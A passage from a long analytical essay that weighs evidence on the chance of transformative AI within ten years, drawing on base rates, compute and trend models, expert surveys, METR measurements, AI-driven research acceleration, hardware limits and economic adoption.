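The count usually starts in 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop founded the field, so n is 70. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, sets N at 2, a first-year chance of 1 in 2. This gives a probability of 10/81, or 12%, for the next ten years. But applied in 1956, the same rule would have given a 91% chance of success by 1966, which was far too high even then. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the probability for the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. It is 5.6% with 1 in 100 and 0.9% with 1 in 1,000 (own calculations).

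Counting years ignores how much effort goes into each one. If researchers put as much effort into the next decade as into the previous seven decades, those ten years should count as 70 trials. With a first-trial chance of 1 in 300, the probability for the decade then rises from 2.6% to 16% (own calculation). Davidson counted researchers' time and computing power as well as years. Karnofsky summarizes Davidson's best guess for AGI as 8% by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18%, and 20% by 2100. *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's introduction, defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

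The method's main weakness is that somebody has to choose the first-trial chance. The formula is still useful because it shows that 70 years of failure are weak evidence against success in the next ten, though a commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explanation called the method useless, objecting that there was never a clear-cut "first trial". Counting Hanson's booms instead of years gives an even higher answer, since Laplace's rule gives the fourth boom a 1 in 5 chance after three failures (own calculation). The formula also ignores what AI can already do, so it would give the same 2.6% if the best program of 2026 could only play draughts.

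### Computing power

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, drafted a forecast that used more information. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then when someone could afford it, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets.

Nobody had trained such a model, so she based her estimates of the computation required on biology. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years (own calculation). This was roughly her lowest "biological anchor". The highest, about 10⁴¹, was an estimate of all the computation it took for the human brain to evolve. She gave most weight to estimates in between and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

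The anchors were so far apart that the result depended mostly on how she weighted them. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations in 2022 without producing transformative AI, which is evidence against the lowest anchor but is little evidence for or against the others.

Epoch AI later replaced the biology with scaling laws, the measured relationship between the computation used to train an AI model and the model's errors. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that this newer method, with its default settings, gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median arrival year of 2036. Those settings continue past trends, and the result was not the considered view of Epoch's staff. It also depends on the assumption that an AI model that predicts human work well enough can do that work, which scaling laws can't establish.

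### Extending current trends

Forecasters can now measure how much AI helps the people who build it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on this measurement. One of its milestones is the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

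The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), combines three methods in a weighted mixture. One extends the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. Another extends the revenue of the leading AI company. The third, which gets the most weight, extends "coding uplift", or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In its simplest form, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

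time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift today (u) of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift at the milestone (U) of 20. These put the milestone 21 months away, in spring 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.04, which he treats as something like a lower bound, the milestone moves to spring 2030. So even a large error in today's uplift moves the date by only about two years, as long as the growth continues. A doubling time of 12 months with his other guesses gives late 2030 (own calculations).

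Much of the evidence for that growth comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift. The estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and the forecasters suspect that the staff overestimate. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is only slightly reassuring, because the same person chose the inputs for each method, and the forecasters admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

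Some forecasters adjust a model's output for errors they haven't found. Brendan Halstead lowered one model's estimate of the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. An earlier model predicted a slightly more advanced milestone in December 2028, but Eli Lifland chose 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

The forecasts changed again in November. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all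 cognitive tasks before 2028. In the figures Ord used in March, Kokotajlo gave this only a 27% chance by 2028.

All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out 2027 would lower a 50% forecast to 35% (own calculation). This adjustment matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026.

The forecast also depends on the step from automating AI research to automating other work. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's findings are evidence only about automating AI research, so they should not change the minds of people with late timelines. These people often accept that AI research may be automated, but expect slow data collection in other fields to hold AI back afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI news closely, has a forecast nearer to the AI Futures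 Project's. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys collect more opinions, but the answers depend heavily on the question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

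The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 20% by 2039, which suggests something like 15% by the end of 2036 (own estimate). Superforecasters, who are about the closest thing to the outsiders Hanson wanted to see convinced, also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

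The same experts gave higher probabilities when FRI asked about AI's effect on the world. On average, they gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as agriculture did, and an 11% chance that it would matter about as much as the rise of humans. The total of 35% is closer to a forecast of transformative AI, and well above their 20% for AGI a year earlier. The gap may reflect that AI could transform the world without beating professionals in every occupation, but the experts may also have answered the two questions inconsistently.

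In a December 2024 survey, AI Impacts found a much larger inconsistency among people who publish AI research. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Hanson, who had noticed the same kind of gap in an earlier survey, thinks people trust simple theories too much and neglect messy details when they consider something abstract and distant.

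The wording also affects forecasts for the next ten years. In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents put the probability for all tasks at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which suggests about 28% by 2036 (own interpolation). For all occupations, the probability did not reach 10% until 2037.

A small survey from October 2026 shows how much a looser definition can raise estimates. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so some of that 52% must expect one soon.

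In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a platform where anyone can enter and update a prediction, was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. To count, a system must pass a long conversation test and exams, write code, and assemble a model car, so an AI that automated all office work but couldn't handle small parts would not qualify.

### How earlier forecasts fared

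Experts have underestimated AI on several tests. AI achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert thought that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours.

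The AI Impacts surveys show the same pattern over a longer period. The forecast year for a 50% chance of machines that do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If respondents had expected to keep moving their dates earlier, they should have chosen earlier dates to begin with. Still, none of this shows that they are wrong about transformative AI. Solving competition problems is a much narrower achievement, and people who underestimate progress on tests may also underestimate how much work remains after AI passes them.

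The AI Futures Project has forecast some developments too early and others too late. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had moved their forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. By April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The group estimated in April that the world was moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in August it estimated 70 to 90%. In November, it judged that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

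The change on uplift is the most surprising, because uplift had been one of the scenario's worst predictions. The AI Futures Project said it had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers when it published *AI 2027*, since METR had not yet published a study in which AI slowed them down. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given the acceleration METR later reported only about a 4% chance. Such an unexpected result is a reason both to revise the forecast and to check the measurement.

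### Who makes the forecasts

METR's measurement is difficult to check because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR can't get access without Anthropic's cooperation. The article also describes how closely connected people in the field are. Cotra, whose 2020 forecast relied on biology, now works at METR and is married to Paul Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board and has issued some of the most alarming recent warnings.

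People who expect AI to change everything soon are more likely to make a career of forecasting it or to join an AI company, so agreement among forecasters and AI company employees is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random. Hanson asks how many believers share the same reasons. If fifty forecasters all changed their predicted dates because of one METR report, a donor should count that as one piece of evidence.

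AI company staff know things that outsiders don't, but they also have a financial interest in seeming close to success. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. An outside researcher gave this only about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers who expect automated research soon, because if none of them expected it, that would be good evidence against an early date. That is sensible, but the weight should be small if many of them would say the same thing whether or not they were close.

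Selection can also bias surveys in the other direction. In 2023, AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading venues to take its survey, and about 10% replied. It thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. FRI's experts also disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from this disagreement and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A panel's median can therefore hide how much its members disagree and how uncertain each of them is.

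### Combining the estimates

Someone who doesn't know which method is right can average the methods' estimates, weighting each by how likely its method is to be right. The table does this for transformative AI by the end of 2036 (own calculations). The weights are illustrative, and so is the 70% for trends, because the AI Futures Project forecasts a different event from transformative AI.

| Method | Ten-year probability | Weight | Contribution |
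|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, first-year chance of 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 30% | 0.8 points |
| FRI's expert panel | 15% | 40% | 6 points |
| Epoch AI's computing-power model | 50% | 10% | 5 points |
| Current trends continue | 70% | 20% | 14 points |
| Total | | 100% | 26% |

More than half of the total comes from the trend forecast, although it has only a fifth of the weight. Someone who distrusts the two faster methods might give them weights of 5% each and the base rate a weight of 50%, which lowers the total to 13%. Dropping both methods and giving the base rate a weight of 60% lowers it to 7.6% (own calculations).

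With only two views, a slow one that gives probability b and a fast one that gives q, the average passes 10% when the weight on the fast view is more than

w = (10% − b)/(q − b)

If b is 2.6% and q is 70%, giving the fast view a weight of only 11% brings the combined probability to 10%. Someone who puts the odds at eight to one against the AI Futures Project being right would therefore still arrive at a probability above 10%.

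This method suits someone who thinks one of the views is right. If both are noisy readings of the same evidence, it can make more sense to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives extreme views less influence. The fast view then needs a weight of 32% for the result to reach 10% (own calculation). Neither rule is correct in general, but under both, the result can exceed 10% even if the fast view has less than half the weight.

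The definition of the event can matter more than the averaging rule. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. But he gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing even half of those jobs within ten years of AGI's arrival, and a 25% chance that it will be doing so in less than three.

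His figures imply about a 54% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, but about a 20% chance that AI does half of all knowledge work by then, assuming the delay between the two doesn't depend on when AGI arrives (own calculations). If q is 20% instead of 70%, the fast view needs a weight of 42% instead of 11% for the average to exceed 10%. Alexander thinks the delay could be very short if a highly intelligent AI organised its own adoption. The earlier date may also be the relevant one for catastrophic risk, because an AI could become dangerous before most companies had adopted it.

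## Technical conditions that would make a high near-term probability reasonable

The probability p depends mostly on how much weight forecasts based on current trends deserve. Those forecasts have implications that people can check now. If they are right, one method should improve AI at many kinds of work, including work nobody prepared it for. AI should complete long tasks reliably and speed up the research that produces its successors. Companies should be able to keep buying the chips and power they need, and AI's remaining weaknesses should be shrinking.

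### One method for many tasks

Hanson expects slow progress partly because he thinks intelligence consists of many specific tools. He told AI Impacts that workers, companies and nations are effective mostly because of many small things, and that the few most general ones add relatively little. Finding one part of intelligence would be a breakthrough if there were only ten, but would help only slightly if there were 100,000. He suspects that people who expect breakthroughs are thinking of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, whose ability was so unusual that they are tempted to look for a few simple causes.

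If Hanson is right, training an AI to program should do little to improve its legal work, whereas it should help with both if the near-term probability of transformative AI is high.

One broad measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Other models improved by only 6 points a year. On this trend, the best score would reach about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, slightly above the trend line.

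A rising index is only moderate evidence against Hanson. Companies could raise it by collecting practice problems separately for law, medicine and programming, which would be the tool-building he describes, but within one model. It is also unclear how much improvement a point represents. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no measure like degrees Celsius, where each additional unit always means the same increase. The change from 6 to 14 points a year therefore doesn't show that AI in general is improving more than twice as fast.

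ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, which makes the test, reports two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% and 99.9%. It ran the model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories.

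This extra memory mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result on the Standard harness. OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Some news coverage confused the two tests. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

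ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But people remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the Provider Adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with them. Its features are also not specific to these games, so using them does not make Astra's success less general. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

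In another setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and track moving patrols. Hanson may therefore be right that intelligence needs many specific tools, but people no longer have to build each one. This result is the best evidence so far against using his theory to predict slow progress. However, it comes from games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

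Hanson's account of human evolution also weakens his prediction. He thinks human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that modest improvements in watching, copying and speaking were enough for people to start accumulating culture. If so, a few small improvements can have an enormous effect once they pass a threshold.

### Long tasks done reliably

An AI that can do any five-minute task but no two-week task would be a useful assistant, but it would change the world much less than the industrial revolution did. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced a way to measure how long a task AI models can complete. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes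 half the time. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can do half of everything that takes a person 12 hours.

In its original form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) released a new version with more tasks, which gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are around four months. The horizon grows about 3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, 8-fold if it doubles every four months and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days (own calculations).

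Models are much less reliable than the 50% figures suggest. METR's time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were about 12 hours at 50% success but only 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. For GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, they were about 6.5 hours and 55 minutes. Even 80% is low for work with many steps, because a model with that success rate would complete ten tasks in a row only 11% of the time. If the curve for Opus 4.6 holds at higher success rates, its horizon is about 5 minutes at 95% and 20 seconds at 99% (own calculations). These last two figures extend the fitted curve a long way, but they help explain why people still check the work of a model with a 12-hour horizon.

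The size of the gap also suggests that task length is not the main reason models fail. If a model made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon (own calculation), but for these two models it is 7 to 10 times as long. They must therefore fail some short tasks for other reasons, so being able to work for longer won't be enough to make them reliable.

The choice of test tasks also affects the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The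 best models passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so recent progress is more impressive than some of the growth in those years, which was easier to achieve.

By 2026 the models had become too good for the test to measure precisely. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less (METR, 2026). When a model completes nearly all of them, its 50% point depends on a handful of the longest. If ten tasks of equal length decided the result and the model completed five, one more success would roughly double its estimated horizon, assuming a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.6 (own calculation). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

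METR published a harder test on 20 November, in a paper whose title describes the problem: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But estimates of how long a task would take are less reliable than timings of people who have done it, so the new time horizons may be less certain than the old ones even though the test is better.

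### AI that speeds up AI research

Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff depends on AI that speeds up its own improvement. Whether this feedback loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Suppose each doubling of the total research done so far doubles the AI's research speed r times. To double its speed again, the AI needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as it needed for the previous doubling, but it now works twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year (own calculations).

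| r | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 1,000 years |

The loop sustains itself if r is at least 1. If r is lower, the loop slows down, though a growing supply of chips can keep progress going. Nobody has measured r well enough to say which row applies. As long as people do part of the work, they also limit how fast the rest of it can go.

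A discussion of Kwa's post on research speed at Anthropic includes an extreme example of this limit. If programmers spend half their time on things other than code, and extra code can't replace those things, then even instant coding can at most double their output. More generally, if AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the twofold acceleration, relative to Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025, that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

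Estimates of the acceleration differ, partly because they come from different people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the staff poll figures and the benchmark scores, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an earlier estimate from the Claude Opus 5.5 documentation.

| Estimate | What it measures | Who made it |
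|---|---|---|
| 12x | Staff members' own productivity, October 2026 | Anthropic staff (self-reported) |
| At least 1.5x | Progress, Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| 1.7x | Progress, Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| 1.9x (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| About 2x (1.3 to 3) | Overall progress on well-defined tasks | METR's judgement |

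The staff figure is the least reliable. It comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Still, the 12x and the 1.9x could both be right. If AI made just over half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.9 times as fast (own calculation).

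Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. Its public August risk report called the speedup from AI significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

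METR's result deserves more weight than a company's description of itself, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. But the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's redactions also make METR's work harder to verify. He defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

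The result also does not show that r is above 1. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and the doubled pace could be a one-off gain. At a constant 2x, ten years of progress at the old pace would take five years. If the pace kept doubling every year, to 4x in the second year and 8x in the third, it would take two and a half (own calculation). Measuring the pace again in a year would therefore be more useful than measuring the current pace more precisely.

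Data from other companies point to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For OpenAI's internal research tasks, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier.

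Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as a description of ordinary research. But OpenAI's figures are self-reported too, and four months is a short period. Staff may also give better models harder jobs, so the success rate would rise slowly even if the models improved quickly. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not published any in comparable detail, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they studied.

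### Chips, power and training compute

More computing power drove much of the progress behind these trends by allowing larger training runs and more experiments. A high ten-year probability is reasonable only if the supply of computing power keeps growing, transformative AI arrives before that growth slows, or better software makes up the difference.

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration. If so, software progress can speed up without faster growth in hardware.

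Power supply limits how fast AI data centres can grow over ten years. If the largest one uses 1 gigawatt now and its power use doubles every year, it would use 512 gigawatts after nine years, slightly more than the whole United States uses on average today. If its power use doubles every two years instead, it would reach about 23 gigawatts over the same period, which would be very expensive but not absurd (own calculations). More efficient chips can get more computation from the same power, but power use cannot keep doubling every year throughout the planning period.

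Some recent gains may also be hard to repeat. Reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a company's training budget, doing ten times as much of it raises the total budget by only 9%. Once it takes up half, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total budget by 5.5 (own calculations).

The chip supply could also fail suddenly, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. If the chance of a war or blockade interrupting production were 2% a year, an illustrative figure, the chance over ten years would be about 18% (own calculation).

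These limits make a high ten-year probability less plausible if it is spread evenly over the decade. If current trends lead to transformative AI, it will probably arrive in the first half of the decade, while hardware can still grow quickly. Someone who believes the trend forecasts should therefore lower their p considerably if transformative AI has not arrived by about 2032.

### The gaps that remain

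AI models may improve quickly on tests and still lack an essential skill, such as choosing new directions for research. AI companies can train models on mathematics and code because software can check the answers, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

METR's November test included tasks of this kind. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. These results are the strongest technical evidence against a high p, because AI that cannot tell a promising idea from a useless one would leave the most important part of research to people. Researchers can also measure this gap much better than they could a year ago.

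Two well-known critics think the problem is deeper. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, does not expect large language models to lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks text contains too little about how the physical world works, and that small errors accumulate as a model writes, so a long answer is likely to go wrong somewhere. He would rather build AI that learns to predict what happens in the world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks fail on cases unlike those in their training data, and that reliable AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well.

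Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3 partly answers both. Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own compact notation and used them to plan its moves. When it could run code, it compared its predictions with what happened, which is a way to stop errors from accumulating. Marcus could fairly count a model that writes and runs its own programs as support for combining neural networks with symbols, but for estimating p, it matters more that the combination works than who predicted it. LeCun's objection about the physical world still stands, because a simple game on a screen is very different from a kitchen or a building site.

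Current AI models also fall short at learning on the job. A new employee gets better over months, but a released model's parameters normally stay fixed, so it has to keep anything it learns in notes or stored context. The difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses shows how much a better memory can help within one game, but not that a model can learn a profession the same way. For a high p to be reasonable, an AI would need to be clearly better at a job after three months than in its first week, without retraining.

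AI is probably furthest behind at physical work. In 2019, Hanson doubted that AI researchers could solve all the small, messy problems that insects solve. Weakness at physical work would delay AI's effect on the economy more than its effect on AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. Transformative AI, as defined here, might therefore depend on robots even if dangerous AI does not.

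### Readings to watch for in 2027 and 2028

People who disagree about p can agree in advance on what would change their minds. The table gives possible thresholds for spring 2028, except for the ECI threshold, which is for the start of that year. The ECI and time-horizon figures are extrapolated from current or earlier growth rates, and the others are judgements (own calculations and estimates).

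| Measure | Latest reading | Would raise p | Would lower p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best model | 167 | 184 or more | 176 or less |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.1 hours (spring 2026) | 200 hours or more | 33 hours or less |
| Pace of progress at a leading company, checked by outsiders | about 2x | 4x or more | 1.3x or less |
| New tests of unfamiliar tasks | ARC-AGI-3 nearly solved within months | High scores at the first attempt | Low scores for more than a year |
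| AI-designed evaluations | None useful to METR | METR uses them regularly | Still none useful |
| Supply of chips and power | No bottleneck in sight for a year | Budgets and sites keep growing | Companies cancel or delay the largest training runs for lack of either |

How far a result should move p depends on how much more likely that result is if the trend forecasts are right than if they are wrong. If someone's p is 26% and a result is twice as likely if transformative AI arrives within ten years as if it does not, their p should rise to 41%. A result that is half as likely should lower it from 26% to 15% (own calculations). The rows are not independent, however. The ECI and METR's time horizon both rely mainly on tasks that are easy to check, so good results on both should count for little more than a good result on one. Progress on the evaluations that METR's staff judge by hand would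 be more informative, because sceptics least expect it.

Public scores may also become less informative. The gains that METR measured at Anthropic came largely from models the company had not released, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have paused some of their work over safety concerns. A flat ECI in 2027 could therefore mean either that progress has stalled or that companies have not released their best models, and only people with access to those models could tell which.

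## Economic and social conditions that would make a high near-term probability reasonable

Even if AI matched human experts at nearly every task in 2031, the economy in 2036 could still look much as it does now. Companies would first have to buy the AI, reorganise their work around it and get any legal permission they need to use it. Because transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, p depends on adoption as well as ability.

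In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls this delay the diffusion gap. His estimates imply that AGI arriving at the end of 2031 would have about a one in three chance of doing half of all knowledge work by the end of 2036 (own interpolation). Anyone with a high p has to expect either very early AI or unusually fast adoption, and both should be visible in economic data.

### Spending, work and output

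Companies that expect transformative AI soon would be likely to build more data centres than current demand justifies. Salkunrakentaja's *AI-buumi imee pääomaa velkamarkkinoilta* (2026) puts the big technology companies' expected capital spending at about $750 billion for 2026. They no longer pay for all of it out of earnings. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by August, compared with about $108 billion in the whole of 2025.

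If the equipment lasts five years, the companies need about $150 billion a year in extra profit to recover one year's spending. That is $300 a year from each of 500 million office workers, which a good AI assistant could earn without being transformative. After five years of spending at this level, they would need $1,500 a year per worker (own calculations), which is harder to explain unless they expect AI to replace some of the work. But they may also be spending because they fear falling behind, or because they have misjudged the returns.

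Revenue has grown fast enough to make the spending look less reckless. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that the figure had reached nearly $70 billion by late September 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue has passed $65 billion, according to one unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). None of these figures is audited, and annualised revenue is a projection that holds only if a good recent month repeats.

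If the two companies' combined revenue tripled every year from about $135 billion, it would reach roughly $11 trillion in 2030, or nearly a tenth of the world economy (own calculation). A high p requires somewhat less than that, but revenue must still grow fast for years after the easiest customers have signed up. The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) reports that signs of slower growth at Anthropic were already worrying investors in a week when the Nasdaq 100 index fell 5.5%.

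Use by ordinary firms has grown more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of businesses telling the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by spring 2031 (own calculation). That half would include firms where one person drafts emails with a chatbot, counted the same as firms that had automated their accounts departments.

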